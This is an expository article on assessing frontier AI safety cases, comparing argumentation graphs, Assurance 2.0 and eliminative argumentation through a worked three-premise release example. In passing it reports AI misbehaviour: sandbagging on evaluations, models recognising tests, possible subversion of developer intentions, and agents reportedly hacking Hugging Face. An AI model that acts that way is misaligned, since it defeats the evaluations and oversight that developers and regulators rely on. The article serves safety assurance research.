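# Scoring AI safety cases built on partial evidence with argumentation methods

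## What a safety case is and what partial evidence leaves open

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases, in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the practice has since spread to other fields where a failure can kill people, including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, AI companies and government institutes have been trying to write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

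The evidence for a safety case is usually partial. A developer may have tested its model thoroughly for help with hacking, less thoroughly for help with biological weapons, and not at all for what it does when it runs unattended for a week. Someone still has to decide whether to release the model, and wants to know how strong the current case is. Computational argumentation, the field of computer science that studies how arguments support and attack one another, offers rules for calculating this strength. Safety engineers have their own ways of expressing confidence in a case. Both approaches start from a case in which a reader can see the gaps.

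Before safety cases, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. A safety case is therefore an argument about an outcome, namely that the system's risk is acceptable. A developer who reports testing a model with the best available techniques has described only a process, and must also explain why those tests make the risk acceptable. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the explanation is convincing.

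Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the standard to meet, which in their example is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds. In the same example, anyone with a free account can use the model, and the case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and tooling. Once the gains exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines the finished case and passes it to whoever decides, such as a board or a regulator.

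The effectiveness of safety cases is less certain than their wide use suggests. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that they work, though most practitioners believe they do. Critics have long complained that a poor safety case gives false assurance. Safety engineers call this failure "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the safety argument.

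### Claims, arguments and evidence

Writers usually draw safety cases as diagrams, in one of two common notations. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three elements of one notation, Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE). A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, for example that a model cannot perform some harmful task. Evidence is an artefact that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the rule for inferring a claim from the evidence or lower claims beneath it.

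*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) relies mainly on two of these rules, decomposition and substitution, in its cyber risk template. Decomposition splits a claim into smaller ones. For example, the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk is split into claims that it poses none by each possible route. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to check, such as when the model's failure on a set of exercises is used to show that it is bad at finding security holes. Decomposition is sound only if the list of routes is complete and several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one, while substitution requires the exercises to resemble the real task. The template records conditions like these as side-claims, which appear in extra boxes next to the argument.

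Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has six building blocks and two kinds of connector. Its goals, strategies and solutions correspond to the claims, arguments and evidence in CAE, and its other blocks are context, assumptions and justifications. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because its diagrams are simpler for newcomers. GSN's separate symbol for assumptions is useful when evidence is partial. In CAE, an assumption is another claim with nothing beneath it, so a reader has to notice that the support is missing.

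Their template also allows for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. There are several types, and the distinctions between them matter once the case is turned into a graph.

### The inability argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could do the harm but claims that it will not. A deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. The inability argument is the simplest, and Goemans and colleagues built their cyber template around it.

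Their top-level objective, that there is no unacceptable cyber risk, is qualitative. They avoided a number because they think that nobody can yet reliably evaluate a quantitative risk threshold for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to one would suggest a rigour the field lacks. That warning applies to all attempts to score a safety case, including those that use argumentation methods.

Below its objective, the safety case divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks resemble past ones, so the developer can list risk models for them, each combining a threat actor, a method of harm and a target. The main example is a technical non-expert who uses the AI system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the system cannot raise this person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or higher. At a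 minimum, the developer must examine the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system which cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere.

No one can test that claim directly, so the next step uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose two suites of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string from a target system. One suite covers finding vulnerabilities and the other covers exploiting them. The developer then has to argue that these exercises predict real skill and that the pass mark separates non-experts from apprentices. Ideally, the developer would set the mark through an experiment in which both groups attempt the tasks, although volunteers lack the motives and practical constraints of actual attackers.

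The evaluations are the bottom layer of a safety case. The model may attempt the tasks alone or with some human oversight, or people may attempt them with the model's help. A low score is strong evidence of limited capability only if the evaluators drew out everything the model can do. They may fail through insufficient effort (weak prompts, no tools, no fine-tuning), which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation. The model may also underperform deliberately, which they call sandbagging. In 2024 they thought current models were very unlikely to be capable of it. Developers have since begun to treat a related problem as a current concern. By September 2026, OpenAI was recommending that developers track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds for blocking, as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

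Developers cannot test for attacks that nobody has thought of, so Goemans and colleagues support the branch on novel attacks with evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. They raise two defeaters themselves, that harm could happen before monitoring detects the attack and that a company has strong incentives not to shut down its own model.

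Feakins and colleagues object that this part of the diagram rests the claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The objection is fair, and it concerns more than drawing style, because readers have to work out for themselves why monitoring, revision and an off switch together make the risk acceptable. That explanation depends on a substantial premise, that new attacks will unfold slowly enough for people to respond, and the premise appears in the diagram only through the defeater that denies it.

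### Safety cases in 2026

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies developers use to manage severe risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, started a research agenda on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have since published safety case templates and sketches.

OpenAI publicly took up the idea of safety cases after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called that an "aspirational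 north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

The guidelines that came with the statement include a procedure for finding objections. According to the journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case (in effect, defeaters) and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If staff find something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

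This emphasis on training partly answers a complaint that Feakins and colleagues had made earlier in the year. They argued that most AI safety cases cover only the moment of release, so a developer ends up calling a model safe because its tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft, they said, are safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout development, and test flights without a crash are a small part of the argument for their safety. OpenAI's guidelines had the opposite limit. The Indian Express noted that they covered reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment.

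By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and from internal use to outside customers. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the company had signed agreements two days earlier with four outside assessors, whose first work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims. The first is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, and the last is that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable. A safety case divides up its work in much the same way, but these pieces may not add up to one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the September guidelines but doubted that following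 all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Four gaps

Evidence for a safety case can fall short in four ways. These are easy to confuse, and a scoring method that handles one well may not address the others.

A safety case can list a hazard without including a test for it. The upper part of the cyber template has boxes for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which Goemans and colleagues left out of scope for other safety cases to fill. In a real case, such a box might stay empty because no good test exists, or because the developer released the model before testing for that hazard. These gaps are easy to find, but it is hard to decide how they should affect the score, since a missing test is not evidence that the model is either dangerous or safe.

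A test can also cover only part of a hazard. Studies of people using a model through a chat window don't cover attackers who build an autonomous agent around the same model, and such an agent may be more capable than an attacker using the chat window. Evaluators may also have skipped fine-tuning, or used worse data for it than a nation state would, since a state might have a private database of vulnerabilities. In these cases the diagram looks complete because there is evidence under every claim, but the evidence only partly supports some of the claims.

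The third possibility is that the argument depends on an assumption nobody wrote down. A written assumption without evidence is a milder problem. Goemans and colleagues mark three of these in their template. They assume that every attack is either conventional or novel, which is true by definition. They also assume that the adequacy of the proxy tasks depends only on the choice of tasks and the pass marks, and that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only key reasons a model might score below its ability. Either of these last two assumptions could be false, but reviewers can see them and dispute them. Reviewers would not have that chance if a developer tested one version of a model, then released a later version with web access without saying that it assumes the two are equally capable.

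Last, a hazard can be missing from the list. Lee and colleagues point out that engineers in aviation or nuclear power design to precise specifications and can work through the failure modes systematically, whereas developers discover what an AI model can do only after they have trained it. Governments also do not always disclose the attack methods they know about, which shortens the list further. The usual remedy is to add a claim that the list is adequate, which Goemans and colleagues expect developers to support mainly with third-party assessments. These assessments are weak evidence, because they largely show that informed people did not think of other hazards. Goemans and colleagues suggest that coping with uncertainty about whether developers have identified all the relevant risk models may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. OpenAI's guidelines have a heading for the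 completeness of residual risk, and thezvi, commenting on it, was still worried about "the enumeration pattern".

### An example with three premises

Goemans and colleagues treat their claims as binary, so a claim with adequate evidence counts as wholly true. They acknowledge that real developers would be more confident in some claims than in others, and propose that future work assign probabilities to the claims and carry those probabilities through the structure. A small invented case shows why the gaps make that difficult.

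A developer wants to release a model. The top claim, C, is that the model is safe to release. An argument's weight is the number from 0 to 1 it has before its supporters and attackers are counted, and C has a weight of 0.5. C needs three premises, all of which must hold: cyber risk is acceptable (h1), biological risk is acceptable (h2), and the risk from long autonomous operation is acceptable (h3).

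| Premise | Evidence | Weight of the evidence | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1: cyber risk is acceptable | Evaluation E1 | 0.9 | Defeater D, weight 0.6: E1 did not draw out the model's full ability |
| h2: biological risk is acceptable | Evaluation E2 | 0.8 | None |
| h3: risk from long autonomous operation is acceptable | None | None | None |

The values 0.9 and 0.8 are assumed here; a real developer would have to derive them from evaluation results. D is an objection to E1, not to h1. If the evaluators did a poor job, the model may still pose no hacking threat, but its low score becomes only weak evidence of that.

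The empty row has a real counterpart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that a model built to work for long periods failed during limited internal use in ways that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and that the company paused access. Before that internal use, a developer in the same position would have had no test result that counted against h3, even though h3 would have been false.

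The table also leaves out an assumption that C depends on, that three acceptable risks make an acceptable total. It has no row for a hazard outside the three, such as an ability to persuade people on a mass scale that nobody thought to look for.

Two careful reviewers could score C very differently. One might give C no credit until someone tests h3, because C needs all three premises and h3 has no evidence. The other might score C on the existing tests, lower the score for D, and attach a warning about h3, because nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the company releases a model only when the score of its top claim meets some threshold, the choice between these approaches could decide whether it releases this one.

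## Turning a safety case into a graph of claims, support and objections

The two reviewers must turn the case into a graph before they can calculate a score for C. Some kinds of graph don't show that the test for h3 is missing, so the choice of graph can settle part of their disagreement before either of them picks a scoring rule.

### Arguments that attack one another

The simplest kind of graph contains only arguments and arrows between them, where an arrow from D to E1 means that D attacks E1. The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced it in 1995, and *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) describes it as central to formal argumentation research. In Dung's framework, whether someone should accept an argument depends only on the pattern of arrows, not on what the arguments are about.

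A semantics is a rule for picking out the acceptable arguments. The most cautious of the standard semantics produces the grounded extension. This set starts with every argument that nothing attacks. It then adds every argument whose attackers are each attacked by something already in the set, and this step repeats until the set stops growing. If F(S) is the set of arguments whose attackers are each attacked by a member of S, then the grounded extension is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. In a finite graph, applying F repeatedly from the empty set reaches it.

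Suppose the developer answers the defeater D with a reply, R: a second team fine-tuned the model, gave it better tools and reran the exercises, and the scores barely moved. The graph is now a chain, R → D → E1, and the calculation takes three steps:

- F(∅) = {R}, because R is the only argument without an attacker.
- F({R}) = {R, E1}, because E1's only attacker is D, and R attacks D.
- F({R, E1}) = {R, E1}, so the set has stopped growing.

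The reply R defeats the defeater D, so E1 is acceptable again. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the same effect in defeasible logic, where new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. Defeating a defeater restores the premise it had cancelled. Without R, the calculation stops at F(∅) = {D}, so E1 is not acceptable.

If someone then uses D to dispute R, so that D and R attack each other, every argument has an attacker and the grounded extension is empty. Preferred semantics would instead give two acceptable sets, {R, E1} and {D}. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, groups preferred semantics with the approaches that can give an argument more than one status. A reviewer who presumes that a system is unsafe until convinced otherwise has good reason to prefer the empty grounded extension.

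Dung's framework accepts the case as a whole much more readily. Without R, which the developer in the example does not have, the graph contains four arguments, C, E1, E2 and D, and one attack, from D to E1. Nothing attacks C, so C enters the grounded extension at the first step, and would do so even if the developer had run no evaluations. The framework accepts any argument that nothing attacks, whereas a safety case needs supporting evidence to be accepted.

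### Adding support and weights

A bipolar argumentation framework adds a second kind of arrow, for support. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) defines a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) as a set of arguments, the attacks between them, the supports between them, and a function that gives each argument a numerical weight. The weight can be any real number, but most work on scoring keeps to the range from 0 to 1. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which uses a QBAF to score decisions about AI-generated metadata, notes that the framework does not determine the weights. An assessor has to supply them before anyone can score the graph. A gradual semantics then calculates the arguments' strengths from the weights, supports and attacks.

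In the example, the nodes are C, E1, E2 and D, each with the weight it already has. E1 is evidence for h1 and E2 is evidence for h2, but a node in a QBAF has no internal parts, so both support arrows run to C itself. An attack arrow runs from D to E1. Written out, the arguments are {C, E1, E2, D}, the supports are {(E1, C), (E2, C)} and the only attack is (D, E1).

The graph loses two pieces of information from the original case. The first is that C needs all three premises at once. In the QBAF, E1 and E2 are separate reasons for C, and either would give it some support alone. The second is h3, which had no evidence and so produced no node or arrow. A reader who saw only the graph could not tell whether the developer had no evidence for h3, had never considered long autonomous operation, or had a model that cannot run autonomously at all.

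*A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues) checks two established scoring rules for QBAFs against a list of properties. Under both rules, an argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its weight as its strength, and adding a supporter never lowers that strength. C starts at 0.5, so a developer with no tests would score exactly 0.5. Nothing attacks C directly, so its score cannot fall below 0.5, however badly E1 and E2 turn out.

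Giving h1, h2 and h3 their own nodes, each supporting C, would not let the untested h3 lower C, because a supporter can only raise the claim it supports. The evaluations would support h1 and h2, but the modeller would have to choose a weight for h3. With a weight of 0, h3 has no effect on C, because both rules ignore a supporter of zero strength. With a positive weight, h3 raises C although nobody has tested it. The modeller could instead add an attacker labelled "nobody has tested h3", but would then have to decide how strongly a missing test counts against release, which is what the reviewers disagreed about.

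Safety engineers have noticed the same ambiguity in their own diagrams. In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways that several things can support one claim. In fusion, several sources bear on the same claim, such as two independent analyses that each indicate that engineers have mitigated a hazard. In logical combination, the supports are different claims, which the conclusion may need jointly. GSN uses the same "supported by" arrow for both, so experts must judge which one is meant. Someone who copies the arrows of a GSN diagram into a QBAF treats them all as fusion.

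In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) argue that when a positive safety case breaks a claim into smaller ones, it nearly always needs all of them rather than just one. They apply this even to a system with two redundant parts, either of which can keep it safe. The developer still has to show that the system is safe with both parts working, with only the first working, and with only the second working, because nobody knows in advance which part will be working, and two working parts might interfere with each other. The only exception they know of in a positive case is a template that offers alternative designs, of which any actual system uses one.

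### Writing the premises into the nodes

Rago and colleagues use a statement graph. Each node is a statement, written as a pair ⟨premises, claim⟩ to show what the claim depends on. The claim is a single sentence or its negation. The premises are one or more such sentences joined by "and", or just "true" if the statement depends on nothing else. Each statement also has a weight from 0 to 1.

The arrows in a statement graph follow from what the nodes contain, so the modeller does not draw them. One statement supports another if its claim matches one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its claim negates one of them. If c stands for "the model is safe to release", C becomes ⟨h1 ∧ h2 ∧ h3, c⟩ and E2 becomes ⟨true, h2⟩. E2 supports C because its claim, h2, is one of C's premises.

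If E1 were ⟨true, h1⟩, D could not attack it, because E1 would have no premise to negate. D is the objection that the evaluators did not draw out the model's full ability, which only makes sense if E1 relies on the assumption that they did. The modeller therefore has to write that assumption down as a1, "E1 drew out the model's full ability". E1 is then ⟨a1, h1⟩ and D is ⟨true, ¬a1⟩. E2 relies on a similar assumption, which this version leaves out because nobody has challenged it. A stricter modeller would include it.

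| Part of the case | In the QBAF | In the statement graph |
|---|---|---|
| C, weight 0.5 | Node C | ⟨h1 ∧ h2 ∧ h3, c⟩ |
| E1, weight 0.9 | Supports C | ⟨a1, h1⟩, supports C at h1 |
| E2, weight 0.8 | Supports C | ⟨true, h2⟩, supports C at h2 |
| D, weight 0.6 | Attacks E1 | ⟨true, ¬a1⟩, attacks E1 at a1 |
| h3 | Absent | A premise of C with no supporter or attacker |

The statement graph shows h3 as a premise that nothing supports or attacks, and Rago and colleagues call a statement like C incomplete. A QBAF rule computes a node's strength by pooling everything that supports or attacks it. The method of Rago and colleagues first scores each premise from the evidence for and against it, then combines the premise scores into a strength for the statement. E2 can therefore raise the score of h2 but cannot make up for a weak h1, whereas it could if both evaluations were linked directly to C.

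In a statement graph, an objection can attack a premise but not a claim. Suppose a reviewer worries that the model could persuade people on a mass scale. None of C's premises mentions persuasion, so no arrow can run from the objection to C until someone adds a premise such as h4, "no other hazard is serious". Someone must also add the assumption that three acceptable risks make an acceptable total before a reviewer can attack it. In the QBAF, the reviewer can attack C directly. Adding premises is useful because it makes unstated assumptions explicit, but it depends on whoever builds the graph. If a developer leaves a premise out, the graph cannot represent the corresponding objection.

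### Where an objection attaches

D is an objection to the test, not to the claim that the model is safe. Argumentation researchers call this an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the link between evidence and claim. A rebutting defeater is an objection to the claim itself. For example, if a security researcher showed the model breaking into a replica of a water company's control network, this objection (B) would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that h1 is false. It would be just as damaging if E1 had been a perfect test. An objection can also target the evidence itself, for example if the scores turn out to come from an older version of the model.

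The difference determines what the developer has to do next. A better evaluation could answer D, but rerunning E1 won't answer B. To answer B, the developer has to change the model or its safeguards, or show that the demonstration was flawed.

In the statement graph, B is ⟨true, ¬h1⟩ and attacks C at h1. B does not attack E1, so h1 has both a supporter and an attacker, which represents the situation fairly. The four-node QBAF has no h1 to attack, so B has to attack C directly, as if it were an objection to the whole release.

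D causes no problem in the QBAF as long as E1 supports only one claim. Arrows in a QBAF can only point to nodes, so an objection to a link has to attack the evidence instead. Suppose each exercise in E1 took several hours, and the developer also cites E1 as some evidence for h3. A reviewer objects that a few hours of hacking exercises do not resemble a week of unattended work. This objection applies only to the link from E1 to h3, but in the QBAF it also weakens E1's support for h1. In a statement graph, the developer writes a separate statement for each use of the evaluation, and the objection negates a premise that appears only in the statement for h3.

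Safety notations differ in how they let an objection target a step of reasoning. GSN has an extension for objections in which a challenge can point to a link or a box. In Assurance 2.0, the method Bloomfield and colleagues describe, every step of reasoning has its own node, so an objection, called a defeater, can point to that step, a claim, a piece of evidence or another defeater.

### True, false or unsupported

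Assurance 2.0 checks the logic of a case by marking every claim as true, false or unsupported, working upwards from the bottom of the diagram. It does not calculate a strength at this step.

A claim with nothing beneath it counts as unsupported. An assumption counts as true if the developer has labelled and justified it. Evidence is linked to the rest of the graph through two claims, one above the other. The lower claim only reports the measurement, for example that the model solved few of the exercises, and counts as true if the evidence exists. The upper claim interprets the measurement, and its status depends on how well the evidence discriminates. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of the ratio P(E | claim) / P(E | not claim), or its logarithm, where E is the evidence. If a low score is much more likely from a harmless model than from a dangerous one, the ratio is high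 and the claim counts as true. If the evaluators tested so badly that a dangerous model would also have scored low, the ratio is close to 1 and the claim is unsupported. Strong evidence against the claim makes it false.

A claim higher in the graph is true when all the claims beneath it are true, and unsupported otherwise. A false claim beneath it makes it unsupported rather than false, because a case shows that its premises are sufficient for the conclusion but not that they are necessary. Inferring that C is false because h3 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent.

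Most defeaters in Assurance 2.0 are exploratory, which means they call something into question without claiming its exact opposite. A refuted defeater has no effect. One that is true, or that nobody has yet investigated, makes the affected claim unsupported, whatever other evidence the claim has. If the defeater points to a reasoning step, the affected claim is that step's conclusion. An exact defeater states the negation of the claim it points to, so the claim is false if the defeater is true.

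In the example, D is a doubt about the step from E1 to h1, and nobody has investigated it, so h1 is unsupported. E2 makes h2 true. h3 has nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported, and so is C. If the developer refutes D, h1 becomes true, but C remains unsupported because of h3. The calculation does not use D's weight of 0.6, so a far-fetched doubt would have had the same effect as a serious one.

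These rules require all three premises, which the QBAF did not. But they give C the same status whether nobody has tested h3, a test has shown that h3 is false, or D is the only open problem, so a reader has to trace the diagram downwards to find out which. Bloomfield and colleagues add that "unsupported" can amount to "false", depending on the wording. If the top claim is that the system is safe, lack of support means the case needs more work, but if it is that the argument establishes the system's safety, an unsupported claim has in effect failed.

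The developer's labels can also change the result. If the developer marks h3 as an assumption and writes a justification for it, h3 becomes true and C can become true too. The developer could also accept D as a residual risk, which would make D count as false. Human reviewers have to judge whether such justifications are good enough, and the propagation rules treat them as sufficient unless a reviewer attaches a defeater.

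Bloomfield and colleagues designed the rules so that the statuses show which parts of a case are still open. They expect the developer to have refuted every defeater, or accepted it as a residual risk, by the time evaluators receive the case, so defeaters should be active only while people are developing or probing it. They also support separate numerical estimates of confidence, but strictly only for cases with no open parts.

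### Building confidence by removing doubts

Some safety engineers use eliminative argumentation, in which the developer starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason it might be. Bloomfield and colleagues trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that one could establish a scientific theory by ruling out the ways it could be false. Charles Weinstock, John Goodenough and Ari Klein turned it into a method for assurance, and engineers have since applied it to several systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

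In the example, the developer would state that the model is not safe to release and list the reasons as ¬h1, ¬h2 and ¬h3. The list is an "or" here, since any one of these would make the release unsafe, so the developer has to refute all three. E2 refutes ¬h2. E1 would refute ¬h1 if the developer could first answer D. Nothing refutes ¬h3, so it stays on the list as an open doubt. This format therefore makes it easy to see the gap that disappeared from the QBAF.

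Refuting every reason on the list shows that the model is safe only if the list is complete. Bloomfield and colleagues' rules reflect this. A claim resting on an "or" becomes true if any reason beneath it is true, but if all of them are false, it becomes unsupported rather than false. The developer needs a separate argument that there are no other reasons. Eliminative argumentation therefore still does not solve the problem of the missing hazard, though asking "what could make this unsafe?" may turn up more hazards than asking for evidence of safety.

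*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes using a large language model to propose more defeaters for the list. Three reviewers assessed 171 of the proposals and found that about 52% were concrete about what the problem was, where it lay and why it mattered. About 5% were beyond repair, for instance because they were irrelevant or incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases, and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to them. About 30% of the defeaters in that study came only from the model, and about 23% only from the people. Neither source was enough by itself, but the study is small and cannot show how many defeaters both missed. Using a language model is less risky here than in most safety work, because an invented defeater wastes a reviewer's time but does not make the system look safer than it is.

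Viger describes confidence as rising as the developer deals with defeaters, and the defeaters that remain as residual risks. It would be a mistake to use the share of defeaters removed as a score, because that share depends on how the doubts are divided. In the example, the developer has removed one doubt of three. If the developer split ¬h2 into ten narrower doubts and refuted each with E2, they would have removed ten of twelve with no new evidence.

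### Earlier attempts at a formal semantics

For a long time the two fields had little contact. In 2015 Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, noted that the journal *Argumentation* had published more than 1,000 articles without one reference to assurance cases (the general term for such cases, whether about safety or another property). An early exception was a 2013 workshop in Japan called Argument for Agreement and Assurance. In a paper for that workshop, *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) argued that the reasoning in a case should approach the standards of mathematical proof.

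In 2014, Toshinori Takai and Hiroyuki Kido came closer to argumentation with an addition to GSN for handling changes to a case. Rushby traces their addition to Carneades, a system in which arguments for and against a conclusion have weights and the user picks a standard of proof. Under the preponderance standard, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument for it outweighs every undefeated argument against it. The weights determine only whether the conclusion stands, not how strong it is.

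The Assurance 2.0 team instead translated the framework's rules into logic programming. Each claim becomes a line of a program that lists the claims it depends on and the condition that no defeater holds. The language can distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one because it can express both "this is false" and "nobody has proved this". A solver then works out which claims follow. As of 2024, the team's own graphical tool could not yet reason about refuted claims as its report describes.

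*OntoGSN* (Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues, 2025) encodes the whole GSN standard, including its extension for objections, as a set of definitions and 58 rules that software can query. An objection, called a defeater, can challenge a box or the relation between two boxes. The rules mark the affected parts as "in doubt" or "defeated" but do not score them. The demonstration concerns the robustness of large language models against adversarial attacks, and one question the system is meant to answer is which goals a defeater called "Jailbreak" affects.

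Two recent proposals calculate confidence in a case's claims. Herd and colleagues represent each element of a case by degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and assign a mathematical operation to each kind of arrow. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, argues that existing quantitative methods cannot account for defeaters, and presents a language, Certus, that can. In Certus, an assessor writes a vague judgement such as "very high belief", and formally defined rules carry these judgements up to the top claim. Neither is a gradual semantics of the kind researchers use for QBAFs.

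Rushby doubts that any of this belongs in the evaluation of a finished case. He thinks defeasible reasoning suits situations that require a reasonable conclusion from inconsistent information, such as a robot with conflicting sensors or a debate about ethics. He argues that the developers and reviewers of a safety case should resolve the inconsistency and then apply ordinary logic. He allows that one might investigate a case by proposing defeaters and calculating their consequences. His position is sound where a regulator can refuse any case with open doubts, but it is less useful to a company that will decide about a release next week with h3 still untested and needs to know how much that matters.

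Graydon raises a more practical objection in *Formal Assurance Arguments*. Of the 20 papers he selected that proposed or discussed formal arguments in safety and security, few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. Formal notation also shuts out managers, operators and certifiers who cannot read it. His survey predates most of the work above and covers symbolic and deductive logic, not scoring, but a developer who wants to score a safety case should expect to be asked for evidence that scoring helps.

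Two literature searches found no published AI safety case scored with gradual semantics. The second was small, with one query on this question among preprints since 2025 and two on assurance cases in general, so such a case may exist. One of its closest results, *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, scores arguments for and against decisions about metadata. It proposes checking, before any scoring, that each source applies to the item in question, and excluding those that do not. A safety case would need the same check to exclude evaluations of the wrong version of a model.

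## Setting the starting weight of a claim from evaluation results

Both kinds of graph need a starting weight for each evaluation before anyone can calculate a strength, and the example has so far assumed 0.9 for E1 and 0.8 for E2. The failure rate in the test report is the wrong number to use, because it doesn't show how the model compares with people of known skill. Suppose E1 consists of 40 capture-the-flag exercises and the model solved two, a failure rate of 95%. If cybersecurity apprentices also solve about two, the score does not separate a harmless model from a dangerous one, and E1 deserves almost no weight. If apprentices solve 30, a score of two is strong evidence, and a score of six would have been nearly as strong.

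Converting a score into a weight requires the same three assumptions as the cyber template: that the exercises represent the hazard, that the model showed its full ability (which D disputes), and that the pass mark is in the right place. The pass mark is easy to overlook, since a report may record only that the model stayed below it. Suppose a harmless model would stay below a strict mark 60% of the time and a dangerous one 2% of the time. Staying below it is then 30 times as likely for the harmless model. With a lenient mark the figures might be 99% and 40%, a ratio of only about 2.5. A score of two could fall below both marks, but a report of "below the mark" would be much stronger evidence that the model is harmless if the mark were strict.

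### Comparing a result with its alternative

Assurance 2.0 uses this comparison, expressed as a ratio, to judge how well evidence distinguishes a claim from its negation. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) traces the ratio's logarithm to the codebreaking work of Good and Turing in the Second World War, and lists it among several confirmation measures, which are formulas for how far a piece of evidence justifies a claim. Let E stand for the low score on E1. If a harmless model would score low with probability 0.9 and a dangerous one with probability 0.1, the ratio P(E | h1) / P(E | ¬h1) is 9. Evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by this ratio. An assessor who gave h1 even odds before the test should now give it odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. This is one way to reach the weight in the example. An assessor who started at a probability of 0.2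 would reach only 0.69.

A high probability can also come entirely from the starting belief. If the assessor was already 90% sure of h1, a useless test with a ratio of 1 leaves the probability at 0.9, and the developer gets the same weight as for the useful test. Two other measures distinguish these cases. Keynes proposed log [P(h1 | E) / P(h1)] in 1921, and Eells proposed the difference P(h1 | E) − P(h1) in 1982. The difference is 0.4 for the useful test and 0 for the useless one.

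Strong evidence can still leave a claim unlikely. Bloomfield and Rushby use the standard example of a medical test that never misses a disease but gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people. A positive result is ten times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one, but if only 1% of the population has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having it.

They therefore first use a confirmation measure, or a similar informal judgement, to decide whether the evidence is weighty enough to admit. The assessor then takes the probability of the claim given the evidence and carries it up the argument. Someone building an argument graph could do the same, giving no weight to a test that fails the first check, however likely h1 seems on other grounds.

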